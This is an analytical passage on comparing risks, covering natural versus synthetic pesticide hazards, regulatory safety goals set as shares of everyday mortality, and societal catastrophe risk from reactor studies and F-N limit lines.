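Plants make toxins that protect them from fungi, insects and larger animals. Ames, Profet and Gold (1990), in *Dietary pesticides (99.99% all natural)*, call these toxins natural pesticides and estimate that Americans eat about 1.5 grams of them per person per day. Cabbage contains 49, counting breakdown products. The US Food and Drug Administration had tested food for 200 synthetic chemicals, including the pesticide residues it thought most important, and found 105, totaling about 0.09 milligrams per person per day. On these figures, plants make 99.99% by weight of the pesticides in the American diet.

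About half of the 1.5 grams comes from coffee, but leaving coffee out hardly changes the percentage. Someone who drinks no coffee still eats about 8,000 times as much natural pesticide as synthetic residue.

By 1990, 27 of the 52 natural pesticides tested in rodents had caused cancer. Those 27 occur in apples, carrots, lettuce, orange juice, potatoes and dozens of other foods, commonly at levels thousands of times higher than those of synthetic pesticides. Ames and colleagues concluded that natural and synthetic chemicals are equally likely to cause cancer in such tests, and that the hazards of synthetic pesticide residues are insignificant by comparison at the doses most people get.

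### The rodent potency index

Weight is a poor guide to hazard because carcinogens vary widely in potency. Aflatoxin, the mold toxin in peanut butter, is about three million times as potent in rodents as alcohol. Ames, Magaw and Gold (1987), in *Ranking Possible Carcinogenic Hazards*, had already proposed an index that accounts for potency. They measured potency by the TD50, the daily dose that halves the proportion of animals still free of tumors at the end of a standard lifetime. If no animals would otherwise have had tumors, this dose gives tumors to half. The index, called HERP (human exposure/rodent potency), is the human daily dose as a percentage of the TD50, with both in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

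The table shows the calculation of the index for one synthetic chemical and one natural one. Ethylene dibromide is a fumigant that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned because of residues in grain. Estragole is a natural component of basil, and the calculation is based on a person eating a gram of dried basil every day.

| | Ethylene dibromide in grain | Estragole in basil |
|---|---|---|
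| Daily dose (mg) | 0.00042 | 3.8 |
| Dose for a 70 kg person (mg/kg) | 0.000006 | 0.054 |
| TD50 (mg/kg) | 1.5 | 52 |
| HERP | 0.0004% | 0.1% |

The fumigant is 35 times as potent as estragole, but a person who eats basil gets a dose of estragole 9,000 times as large as the fumigant dose, so basil's score is about 260 times as high. The score is 0.001% for a liter of chlorinated tap water, 0.03% for a peanut butter sandwich, and 2.8% for a beer.

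Ames and colleagues warn against reading the index as a direct estimate of human risk. If people reacted like rodents and risk were proportional to dose, the lifetime risk would be about 0.7 times the index, or roughly 3 in a million for the fumigant and 720 in a million for the basil. The EPA had put the fumigant's risk as high as 3,000 in a million, using what Ames and colleagues describe as a succession of worst-case assumptions.

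People have used this work to support three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that synthetic residues are a small part of the cancer hazard in food, that high-dose rodent tests are misleading for natural and synthetic chemicals alike, and that residues are therefore acceptable.

### Whether high-dose tests mislead

Laboratories give test animals a nearly toxic dose, known as the maximum tolerated dose, because a weak effect would otherwise be too rare to detect. Ames and colleagues argue that such a dose often kills cells. Neighboring cells then divide to replace them, and dividing cells are more likely to mutate. A chemical that works this way could cause cancer at the test dose and little or none at a dose too low to kill cells.

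This would explain why about half of the chemicals tested turn out to be carcinogens. Laboratories may also prefer to test chemicals they already suspect, and Ames and colleagues admitted in 1987 that they didn't know how many of the chemicals nobody suspected would test positive. They had better evidence that the tests don't reliably predict human cancer. Of 392 chemicals tested in both rats and mice, 226 caused cancer in at least one test, but 96 of those were positive in one species and negative in the other, even though rats and mice are much more like each other than like people.

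The National Research Council's *Carcinogens and Anticarcinogens in the Human Diet* (1996) reviewed the dispute. It noted that only 6% of the positive results from the US government's National Toxicology Program came exclusively from the maximum tolerated dose. This is evidence against attributing most positive results to the highest dose. But the lower doses in these tests are typically a half or a quarter of the maximum, which is still far more than people eat. The report considered the tests useful for screening chemicals but not reliable for estimating human risk.

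The index takes its measure of potency from the tests, so if the tests are misleading, the index may be wrong too. Ames and Gold's comparison still holds if the errors are similar for natural and synthetic chemicals. For example, if risk rises with the square of the dose instead of in proportion to it, the ratio of basil's risk to the fumigant's grows from 260 to about 68,000, while both risks fall below one in a million. The comparison fails if one chemical damages DNA directly, and so carries some risk at any dose, while the other causes cancer only by killing cells. Ames and colleagues therefore marked the chemicals that they thought did not damage DNA, including alcohol, and advised readers to compare chemicals of the same type.

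### Typical servings and average diets

Perera and Boffetta (1988), in *Perspectives on Comparing Risks of Environmental Carcinogens*, objected that the index used average daily intake for pesticide residues but a full daily serving for natural foods. Few Americans eat a gram of basil every day, and they put the average intake of estragole from basil at less than 3.8 micrograms a day, less than a thousandth of the amount in the table above. At that intake, basil scores below 0.0001%, at most about a quarter of the fumigant's score.

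Perera and Boffetta recalculated other entries in the same way. Aflatoxin in peanuts and peanut butter fell from 0.03% to 0.003%. Daminozide, a pesticide then used on apples, scored 0.02% from apples and apple juice, and young children got 5 to 15 times the adult dose. They concluded that man-made pollutants and natural carcinogens in the diet generally have comparable scores, although beer still scored 1.6% in their table.

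Their list was also selective, and it compared single chemicals, while Ames and Gold's argument depends on the combined effect of thousands of them. In *Rodent carcinogens*, Gold, Slone and colleagues (1992) extended the ranking to 80 daily exposures. They expected standard risk assessment to rank the same exposures in a similar order. If they were right, the choice between servings and averages matters more to this dispute than the choice of index.

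Ames and colleagues estimated that people eat 5,000 to 10,000 natural pesticides and their breakdown products. The 52 that had been tested for carcinogenicity were at most about 1% of these, and they weren't chosen at random. Even if only 5% of the rest were carcinogens, there would be about 250 to 500 more. Nobody knows how potent these would be or how much of each people eat, and that matters more than the exact proportion of carcinogens.

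The National Research Council committee compared the potency of more than 200 carcinogens, 65 of them natural, and found no clear difference between natural and synthetic ones. It also agreed that people eat far more of the natural ones. These findings make it likely that synthetic residues are a small part of the total hazard. The committee said only that natural chemicals "may prove to be of greater concern," because the data on concentrations and intake were too poor to settle the matter. It thought the great majority of individual chemicals of both kinds were too scarce in food to pose an appreciable cancer risk, and that excess calories and fat mattered more.

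### Protective substances and evolved defenses

People who eat more fruit and vegetables tend to get less cancer, although these foods contain many natural pesticides. Ames and colleagues accept this and say they are not arguing that natural pesticides necessarily cause much human cancer. They take the large natural dose as a reason to doubt that far smaller synthetic doses matter. But the vitamins and other protective substances in vegetables might outweigh real harm from the toxins. In that case, cabbage could be good for people on balance even if a pesticide residue on it did only harm. A defender of synthetic pesticides can reply that they increase harvests, and that people may eat more vegetables if farmers can grow them cheaply.

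Another objection is that people have evolved defenses against natural toxins but not against synthetic ones. If so, the harmlessness of a large natural dose would not be evidence that a small synthetic dose is safe. Ames and colleagues reply that natural selection does little to remove a susceptibility to cancer in old age, after people have had their children. Aflatoxin has presumably existed since early in evolution, and it still causes cancer in trout, rats, mice and monkeys. Much of the modern diet is also too recent for people to have adapted to it. Potatoes, for instance, spread beyond the Andes only about 400 years ago.

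A companion paper, *Nature's chemicals and synthetic chemicals* (1990), argues that the body's defenses are mostly general and work against both natural and synthetic toxins. For example, how detoxifying enzymes act on a molecule doesn't depend on whether a plant or a factory made it. This is a convincing reply to the idea that nature is benign, but general defenses may not work equally well against every chemical. The National Research Council committee noted that some groups of synthetic and natural chemicals differ in how long they persist in the body and how readily they dissolve in fat, but it doubted that anyone could predict a chemical's carcinogenicity from such properties alone.

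### From a small hazard to an acceptable one

The American Council on Science and Health article *99.99% of Pesticides We Eat Are Produced by Plants Themselves* advises readers who insist on eliminating all pesticides from their diet to "Stop eating." That is a fair answer to someone who demands food with no carcinogens, but not to someone who wants fewer residues, because farmers can often grow a crop they can sell without using a particular pesticide.

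Perera and Boffetta point out that industry has practical ways to reduce most pollution once the hazard is known, while individuals can do little about it. Regulation had already reduced several of the exposures that scored so low. The average American's intake of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, fell from 15 micrograms a day in 1971 to 0.2 in the early 1980s, and intake of DDT and related compounds fell from 29 to 2.3. Ames and colleagues used figures close to the later ones, so their low scores for these chemicals can't show that the regulation was unnecessary.

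Whether to remove a residue depends partly on what replaces it, and Ames and colleagues argue this point better than many people who quote them. They suggested that before banning the fumigant, the EPA might have considered whether irradiated food or moldier grain would be more dangerous than the residue. On their index, a rise in aflatoxin equal to about a seventh of what the average American gets from peanuts would cancel the benefit of removing the fumigant. This comparison is more relevant to the ban than a comparison with basil, because more mold was a possible result of the ban and basil was not a proposed substitute for the fumigant.

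By their figures, only two of the 35 wells shut down in California's Santa Clara Valley as a supposed cancer hazard had a worse hazard score than ordinary tap water. Residents who switched from one of the other 33 to chlorinated tap water may not have reduced their risk.

Ames and colleagues also complain that regulation is inconsistent. Heavy worker exposure to the fumigant scored 140%, about 350,000 times the score for residues in grain, yet federal rules still allowed exposures above the TD50. This is a strong argument for protecting the workers, but it does not by itself justify leaving the fumigant in bread.

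### Margin of exposure

European regulators now compare carcinogens in food by their margin of exposure. They start with a cautious estimate of the dose that causes a small increase, usually 10%, in tumors in animals, and divide it by the dose people get. A larger margin means less concern. The scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) decided in 2005 that a margin of 10,000 or more, based on an animal study, would generally be of low concern, according to EFSA's *Assessing the safety of genotoxic and carcinogenic impurities*.

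The margin is roughly the rodent potency index turned upside down. If risk is proportional to dose at low doses and levels off as more animals get tumors, the dose that gives tumors to 10% of animals is about 0.15 times the TD50. The fumigant in grain then has a margin of about 38,000. The margin for estragole is about 150 for someone who eats a gram of basil a day and more than 140,000 for the average American, so basil falls on either side of the threshold depending on whose diet regulators consider. (A regulator's cautious estimate of the animal dose would make all three margins somewhat smaller.)

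Regulators had previously advised keeping genotoxic carcinogens in food as low as reasonably achievable. EFSA objected that this advice gave them no way to compare one substance with another. The margin of exposure allows that comparison, and the calculation is the same for natural and synthetic chemicals. But it indicates a level of concern and does not quantify the risk. *Risk assessment of genotoxic and carcinogenic substances to be harmonised*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), reports EFSA's view that society must accept the threshold of 10,000 and that decisions about reducing exposure belong mainly to risk managers. Regulators can therefore use the margin without assuming that natural levels of a carcinogen in food are acceptable.

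### The dispute over glyphosate

The 99.99% figure still appears in arguments about pesticides. *Exploring health and toxicity in food choices*, a review article, repeats it and calls the comparative hazards of synthetic residues insignificant. Defenders of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, often say it is less toxic than table salt or caffeine. That is true of the single dose needed to kill a rat, but that dose does not measure cancer risk.

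The lawsuits against Monsanto alleged that it had failed to warn users of its weedkiller Roundup about a risk of cancer. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of them in June 2026, with the majority citing the EPA's approval of a label that had no such warning. Comparisons with natural pesticides in food would have been little help to either side. People who spray a weedkiller can be exposed to much more of it than people who eat traces in bread, and they can wear gloves if they know of a reason to. Ames and colleagues observed in 1987 that buyers of comfrey pills, an herbal product that scored 6.2% on their index, got no warning either, but treating the two products consistently might just as well mean adding a warning to the pills as leaving one off the weedkiller.

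## Safety goals set as a share of everyday mortality

A regulator can turn a comparison into a rule by capping a technology's added risk at a set share of an everyday risk. The plant manager's argument depended on the neighbors having accepted the risk of driving. This kind of rule doesn't depend on such acceptance, since a tiny increase in accidents or cancer might seem negligible even to people who have never accepted either. The regulator still has to give a reason for choosing one share over another.

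### The 0.1 percent goals

After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC adopted its final goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

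Around 1980, accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer killed nearly 20. The goals therefore allow about 0.5 micromorts a year from reactor accidents and 2 from cancer.

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes rival proposals that also started from everyday risks. Chauncey Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper bound of 100 micromorts a year, roughly the level of the routine risks people normally accept. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested 10, which it thought would not significantly raise anyone's annual risk of death. The NRC's accident goal is a two-hundredth of Starr's bound. The disagreement was about how much a plant may add to everyday mortality, and facts about that mortality couldn't settle it. The NRC chose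 0.1% because it expected that people near a plant would then have "no special concern" about living there, and it said that a larger share would not necessarily be significant.

The policy also says that the risks of nuclear power should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2. The final policy includes no numbers for this comparison, so a plant could meet both 0.1% objectives and still be more dangerous than the best alternative.

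Earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, while the final goal averages it over those within ten miles. The larger circle has 25 times the area, so if people lived evenly across it and the plant harmed only those within ten miles, a plant could have passed under the drafts with 25 times the risk that the final goal allows.

### Minimum endogenous mortality

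The German railway industry derives a safety limit from the death rate of children. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) explains the principle, called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). In developed countries, the death rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. MEM allows each technical system 5% of that rate, on the assumption that a person is exposed to 20 systems at once. The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year (10 micromorts), or about one death per billion hours of exposure.

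Starting from the safest age group makes the rule much stricter. The death rate of a whole population is around 1 in 100 a year, and 5% of that would be 500 micromorts. "Endogenous" deaths are those from illness and other natural causes. But the benchmark of 2 in 10,000 is about the total death rate for children at the time, and many of those deaths were accidents. If the benchmark counts those accidents, it already includes some of the technological risk it is supposed to limit.

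In *Is it safe enough?*, the consultant Jan van Veen (2014) quotes a European Union railway rule that uses a similar number. If a technical failure could directly cause a catastrophe, the railway doesn't have to reduce the risk further once the failure happens no more than once per billion operating hours. The rule limits failures per operating hour, while MEM limits deaths per hour of a person's exposure. Van Veen notes that the rule gives no figure for non-technical risks. He finds it "often easy to use" one in a billion "per X" for those as well, but a number used this way no longer has any connection to a death rate.

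### Britain's tolerability limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set its limits as annual probabilities of death rather than as percentages of everyday mortality, and supported them by comparison with everyday and occupational risks. The highest tolerable risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable."

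The limit for workers is close to the death rates in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. American coal mining in 1970, at 1.8 deaths per 1,000 miners, would have exceeded it. The limit for the public is close to the risk of death on British roads in the late 1980s, when traffic killed about 5,000 people a year in a population of 57 million.

| Rule | Everyday risk behind it | Annual limit (micromorts) |
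|---|---|---|
| NRC goal for accidents | 0.1% of about 500 | 0.5 |
| NRC goal for cancer | 0.1% of about 2,000 | 2 |
| MEM | 5% of 200 | 10 |
| British limit for the public | Road deaths, about 90 | 100 |
| British limit for workers | The most dangerous ordinary jobs | 1,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | A very small part of everyday risk | 1 |

The British limit for the public is 200 times the NRC's accident goal, but British regulators don't consider a risk acceptable just because it is below that limit. The NRC's goal is closer in purpose to their "broadly acceptable" level, which is only twice as high.

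### One in a million

One in a million is probably the best-known number in risk regulation, but regulators have applied it to several quantities. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that each reactor's chance of a serious accident should be less than one in a million per year. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same figure, defining a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The comparison indicated the number of deaths but did not justify the choice of probability.

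The US Environmental Protection Agency applies the figure of 1 in a million to lifetime risk, which makes it about 70 times stricter than Britain's annual figure. According to the National Academies, the agency's standards for radioactive emissions to air aim for about this level of cancer risk for people with average exposure. Overy and Richardson (1995), in *Regulation of Radiological and Chemical Carcinogens*, point out that the agency's risk estimates for chemicals are usually upper bounds, while those for radiation are best estimates. A chemical with an estimated risk of 1 in a million is therefore likely to be safer than a radiation source with the same estimate.

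The lifetime figure became established in the regulation of chemicals in food. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as virtually safe. The Food and Drug Administration proposed that level for drug residues in meat in 1973, then changed it to 1 in a million in 1977. Neither number is likely to have come from measuring the risks people accept, because those risks had not changed a hundredfold in four years.

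Comparisons mostly served to defend the limit after it was chosen. A limit of one in a million a year sounds reassuring because it is near the risk of being killed by lightning, but Wilson's tables of everyday risks would equally support a limit hundreds of times higher.

### Whether a small addition is negligible

The argument for ignoring a 0.1% increase in accident and cancer rates is that these rates vary by much more than that from year to year and from town to town, so nobody would notice the increase. Adler and Weinberg make a similar argument about radiation.

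A hazard kills the same number of people however many others die of something else. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant that just meets the NRC's cancer goal. At 2 micromorts per person per year, the plant would kill one of them every five years on average, or eight over 40 years. About 8,000 residents would die of other cancers in that time, so no study could detect the eight. If a cheap change to the plant would prevent those eight deaths, the 8,000 others are no reason to refuse it.

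The percentage can also make a serious hazard look trivial. A contaminated well that killed one person a year would raise the death rate in a town of 100,000 by about 0.1%, yet the town would close the well.

The accident goal is easier to defend. If 1,000 people live within a mile of the plant, a risk of 0.5 micromorts each a year means one expected death among them every 2,000 years. That seems small enough to ignore in most decisions, but the reason is the small number of deaths, not that other accidents kill a thousand times as many people.

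### Accumulation and splitting

If a thousand technologies each add 0.1% of the original risk, together they double it. If each instead adds 0.1% of the current total, including the risk added by earlier technologies, the total grows to about 2.7 times the original (1.001 to the thousandth power). The NRC's wording allows this second reading, because "other accidents" would include those caused by other new technologies.

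MEM seems to account for accumulated risk through its assumption of 20 systems. But 20 shares of 5% make 100%, so a child exposed to 20 systems that each used their full allowance would face double the original risk. The limit also does not restrict the number of systems, so exposure to more than 20 could raise the risk further.

A real doubling is unlikely, because nobody lives within a mile of a thousand nuclear plants, and many technologies replace more dangerous ones or save lives. Medicine and safer cars, for example, have reduced death rates by far more than 0.1%. But the rule itself doesn't prevent a doubling, since it applies to each technology separately, whether or not that technology replaces another.

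The better solution is to limit the total. For radiation, Overy and Richardson explain, international advice caps a person's dose from all controlled sources combined and sets a lower ceiling for each source. The lower ceiling also stops one plant from using up a nearby resident's whole allowance when the benefits go to someone else. This works for radiation because doses from different sources add up in one unit and a few agencies control most of them. No agency tracks all the risks of death a person faces in this way.

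A company may also be able to meet a limit by dividing one hazard into several. The European rule of one failure per billion hours, as van Veen quotes it, applies to each kind of failure separately. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, and each train has 100 functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe. If every function just met the limit, the fleet would have a catastrophic failure every two years on average. If the limit applied to the whole train, the average would be one every 200 years.

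Reactors raise the same problem. In 1986 the NRC also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Because this limit applied to each reactor, a utility that built ten small reactors instead of one big one could have ten times the permitted frequency of large releases at the same site. The advisory committee had supported a partial remedy for splitting within a plant, which was that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of an objective. Eleven issues at 10% each would still exceed the objective together, so someone has to add up their contributions.

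### Stricter limits for safer societies

A limit set as a share of everyday mortality changes whenever mortality does. Death rates among older children in western Europe have fallen to around 1 in 10,000 a year, so recalculating the MEM limit would cut it from 10 micromorts to about 5. A railway that met the old limit could fail the new one without becoming more dangerous, because doctors had become better at treating leukemia.

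The opposite change is harder to defend. By 2022 the US death rate from accidents had risen to nearly 7 in 10,000 because of drug overdoses. Applied to that rate, the NRC's 0.1% would let a plant expose its neighbors to 0.7 micromorts a year instead of 0.5, but more overdoses are no reason for them to accept more risk from the plant.

Differences between countries have the same effect. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, lists MEM among the principles that manufacturers can use to set an acceptable level of risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), manufacturers can base the calculation on statistics from the market where they will sell the car. If the child death rate is four times as high in one market as in another, a car sold there could be four times as dangerous and still meet the target.

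There are reasons to tighten limits as a society becomes safer. Safer societies are usually richer and can afford more protection, and people who expect to live longer have more to lose. But both reasons concern the cost and value of safety, which a regulator could consider directly. Freezing the baseline mortality rate would stop the limit from tightening as mortality falls, but it would also turn the rule into an ordinary fixed number.

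The French railway principle GAMAB avoids most of these problems. It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, so the benchmark is a system that does the same job, and overdose deaths don't affect it.

### Upper limits with a duty to reduce risk

Many of these objections assume that meeting the limit makes a risk acceptable. Defenders of the British system can reply that its upper limits only rule out the worst risks. Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, a company must keep reducing the risk until the burden of further measures would grossly outweigh their benefit. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, which *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) quotes. The judge described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it.

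This is a good reply for the upper limits. The operator of a chemical plant that exposes its neighbors to 50 micromorts a year can't justify the risk by pointing out that driving is worse, because the operator still has to show that it can't reasonably reduce the risk further. The upper limit also protects people when improvements would be very expensive, which a cost test alone would not do.

The reply is weaker when a company can stop reducing risk once it meets a numerical goal. The NRC's 1982 draft would have weighed the cost of further improvements even at plants that already met the goals. The 1983 version said that a plant that met all the goals should need no further cost-benefit analysis. The final policy left out the numerical cost test and described the goals as one factor in licensing decisions, not a substitute for regulations. NRC staff have since explained that the policy was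 not a regulation and mainly influenced how the agency decides whether existing plants need new safety measures. Even so, Knochenhauer and colleagues report a concern among offshore oil specialists that fixed criteria lead analysts to focus on meeting them instead of finding the safest cost-effective design.

A stopping point can still save regulators from studying risks that aren't worth the effort. Suppose preventing a death is worth £2 million, and a hazard exposes 1,000 people to Britain's broadly acceptable level of one micromort a year. Removing the hazard would be worth £2,000 a year, and a proper study could easily cost more. But if the hazard exposes 50 million people to the same individual risk, it kills 50 of them a year, and removing it would be worth £100 million. A regulator would be wrong to screen out the second hazard just because each person's risk is small.

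## Individual risk and the risk of a societal catastrophe

Suppose two hazards each kill an average of 1,000 people a year in a country of 330 million. One kills people one at a time, as falls do, and the other kills a million at once about every thousand years. Each hazard exposes a resident to a risk of about 3 micromorts a year, and if the victims are of similar ages, both reduce life expectancy by the same amount. A risk catalog would therefore list the same figures for both. Cohen and Lee's catalog combined all catastrophes into a single entry.

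Catalogs list individual risk, the chance that one particular person dies from a hazard in a given period. Societal risk is the likelihood of events that kill many people at once, considered for each size of event. Engineers plot it as an F-N curve, which shows the expected number of events per year, F, that kill N or more people. N is on the horizontal axis and F is on the vertical axis, and both axes are usually logarithmic.

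For the first hazard, F is 1,000 a year at N = 1 and zero from N = 2 onward, because no event kills more than one person. For the second, F is 0.001 a year at every N from one to a million, because an event that kills a million people also counts as one that kills "ten or more" or "1,000 or more." Its curve is flat up to a million and then drops to zero. Adding up F over every value of N gives the expected deaths per year, which is 1,000 × 1 for the first hazard and 0.001 × 1,000,000 for the second. Both equal 1,000, so the curve can't be worked out from the average.

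An official could learn the first hazard's death rate quite accurately from a single year's figures, but the second hazard would kill nobody in about 90% of centuries. If it struck every 200 years on average instead of every 1,000, about 61% of centuries would still pass without a death, so a century without deaths is weak evidence about which rate is right. Analysts therefore have to estimate the risk of such events largely from theory.

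### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, no US commercial reactor had had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the risk could not be estimated by counting deaths from such accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of the risk. Its officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, according to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by the failure of the emergency cooling, and combined the estimated probabilities of the steps. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

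The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody in the short term. It then compared 100 reactors, its projection for the country by about 1980, with other causes of disaster. The table gives the average time between events in the United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
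|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The study also included dam failures among the accidents that were much more likely than reactor accidents and could kill at least as many people.

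This is a better comparison than a catalog's because it compares disasters of the same size. Which hazard is more frequent depends on that size. Airplane crashes that kill 100 people are ten times as frequent as earthquakes that kill 100, but earthquakes that kill 1,000 are 40 times as frequent as crashes that kill 1,000.

However, the comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, on the grounds that there were no figures for delayed deaths from other disasters. This left out much of the harm from radiation. At a probability of one in a million per reactor per year, the study predicted fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, most of them appearing over a few decades. Twenty years at that rate would mean 3,400 cancers. The study pointed out that the increase would be hard to detect because the 10 million people exposed would normally get 17,000 cancers a year, but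 the extra cancers would still far outnumber the early deaths in the comparison.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In 1977 the commission set up a seven-member review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds, which the study had given as a factor of five either way for probabilities, were "greatly understated."

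One reason was the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in every 1,000 times operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million. But if just 1% of failures come from a cause that stops both pumps, such as a fire, they fail together about once in 100,000. An analyst who misses that 1% will underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten.

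Some of the study's assumptions overstated the risk. For example, it gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic and that, at worst, they were too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

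The ranking in the table would hold even if the error were much larger than that. If reactor accidents were 100 times as likely as the study estimated, one that killed 1,000 people soon afterward would still happen only once in 10,000 years, compared with once in 25 years for a hurricane that deadly. But readers of the executive summary could not tell how much confidence to place in the figures or how much harm they omitted. Lewis and colleagues found that the summary did not adequately describe the full consequences of accidents and had lent itself to misuse. They also said that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, although the study explicitly left that judgment to a broader part of society.

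The NRC responded on January 18, 1979, in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. In a 1975 press release, it had called the study "soundly based" and the risk very low compared with other risks. The commission now required staff to mention the wide range of uncertainty when they used the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks.

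The commission still supported wider use of the method. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these risks. According to the NRC's history, the accident saved the study from irrelevance.

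### What average death rates leave out

A million deaths at once can do more damage than a million separate deaths. When someone dies in a fall, their town still has its hospital, its power supply and nearly all its people. If a million people die at once in one region, whole families may disappear, and the survivors may lose the doctors, engineers and officials who would have helped them recover. More people may then die of hunger, disease or untreated injuries.

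Deaths that are spread over time also give people a chance to respond. A town where two people a year die at a junction can install traffic lights before many more die there. A hazard that does all its damage in one event gives no such chance, and some of the damage may be permanent.

Someone who thinks every death should count equally can accept all of this. If a disaster kills a million people immediately and another 500,000 through hunger, the average should be based on 1.5 million deaths, which makes it 1,500 a year instead of 1,000. An analyst can also add the loss of homes and institutions. A count of immediate deaths is therefore incomplete, but this doesn't show that a death in a disaster should count for more than a death in a fall.

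### Limit lines for large accidents

Some regulators treat large accidents more strictly than their average death toll would justify. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British specialist in reactor safety, proposed a limit line that set a maximum frequency for each size of radioactive release, with larger releases allowed less often. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that met Farmer's line and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

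Later limit lines apply to deaths. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards* gives their general form as F ≤ C/N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. With α = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Each tenfold range of accident sizes can then contribute about the same number of expected deaths, so the chapter calls this line risk neutral. With α = 2, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

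The Netherlands uses α = 2 and C = 0.001 for hazardous installations such as chemical plants. Reactors aren't in this category, but applying the line to the Reactor Safety Study's estimates for a single reactor shows how much its steepness matters.

| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | Estimate for one reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
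| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |

The reactor's risk is well below the limit for small accidents but ten times the limit for the largest ones. Yet the study estimated an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, 5,000 times lower than the Dutch limit for individual risk. If the line started from the same limit for ten deaths but had α = 1, the reactor would be well within the limit for accidents of every size.

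Dutch local authorities may allow an installation that exceeds the line if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even when an installation is below it.

Another Dutch proposal, from a committee on flood defenses, scores a hazard by adding three standard deviations to its expected number of deaths per year. The first of the two invented hazards, which kills people one at a time, has a standard deviation of about 32 deaths and scores about 1,100. The second has a standard deviation of about 31,600 and scores about 96,000, nearly 90 times as much, although both have the same expected number of deaths.

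Evans and Verlander (1997) object in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. A hazard fails if it crosses the line at a single point, even if it is far below the line everywhere else. Suppose the line is F = 1/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A hazard that kills 1,000 people at a time, 0.0011 times a year on average, fails with 1.1 expected deaths a year, while one that stays just under the line at every size up to 1,000 passes with about 7.5.

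Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two systems. One has an accident that kills ten people every ten years on average, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people every 100 years. Each just meets the line F = 1/N. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit to 2/N, the pair reaches only 55% of it. The owner of both systems could then let accidents become 80% more frequent and still pass.

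Evans and Verlander would instead minimize the average harm from accidents. This removes the inconsistency but leaves open how harm rises with the number of deaths. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate ones can include that in the measure of harm.

### Whether a death in a disaster counts for more

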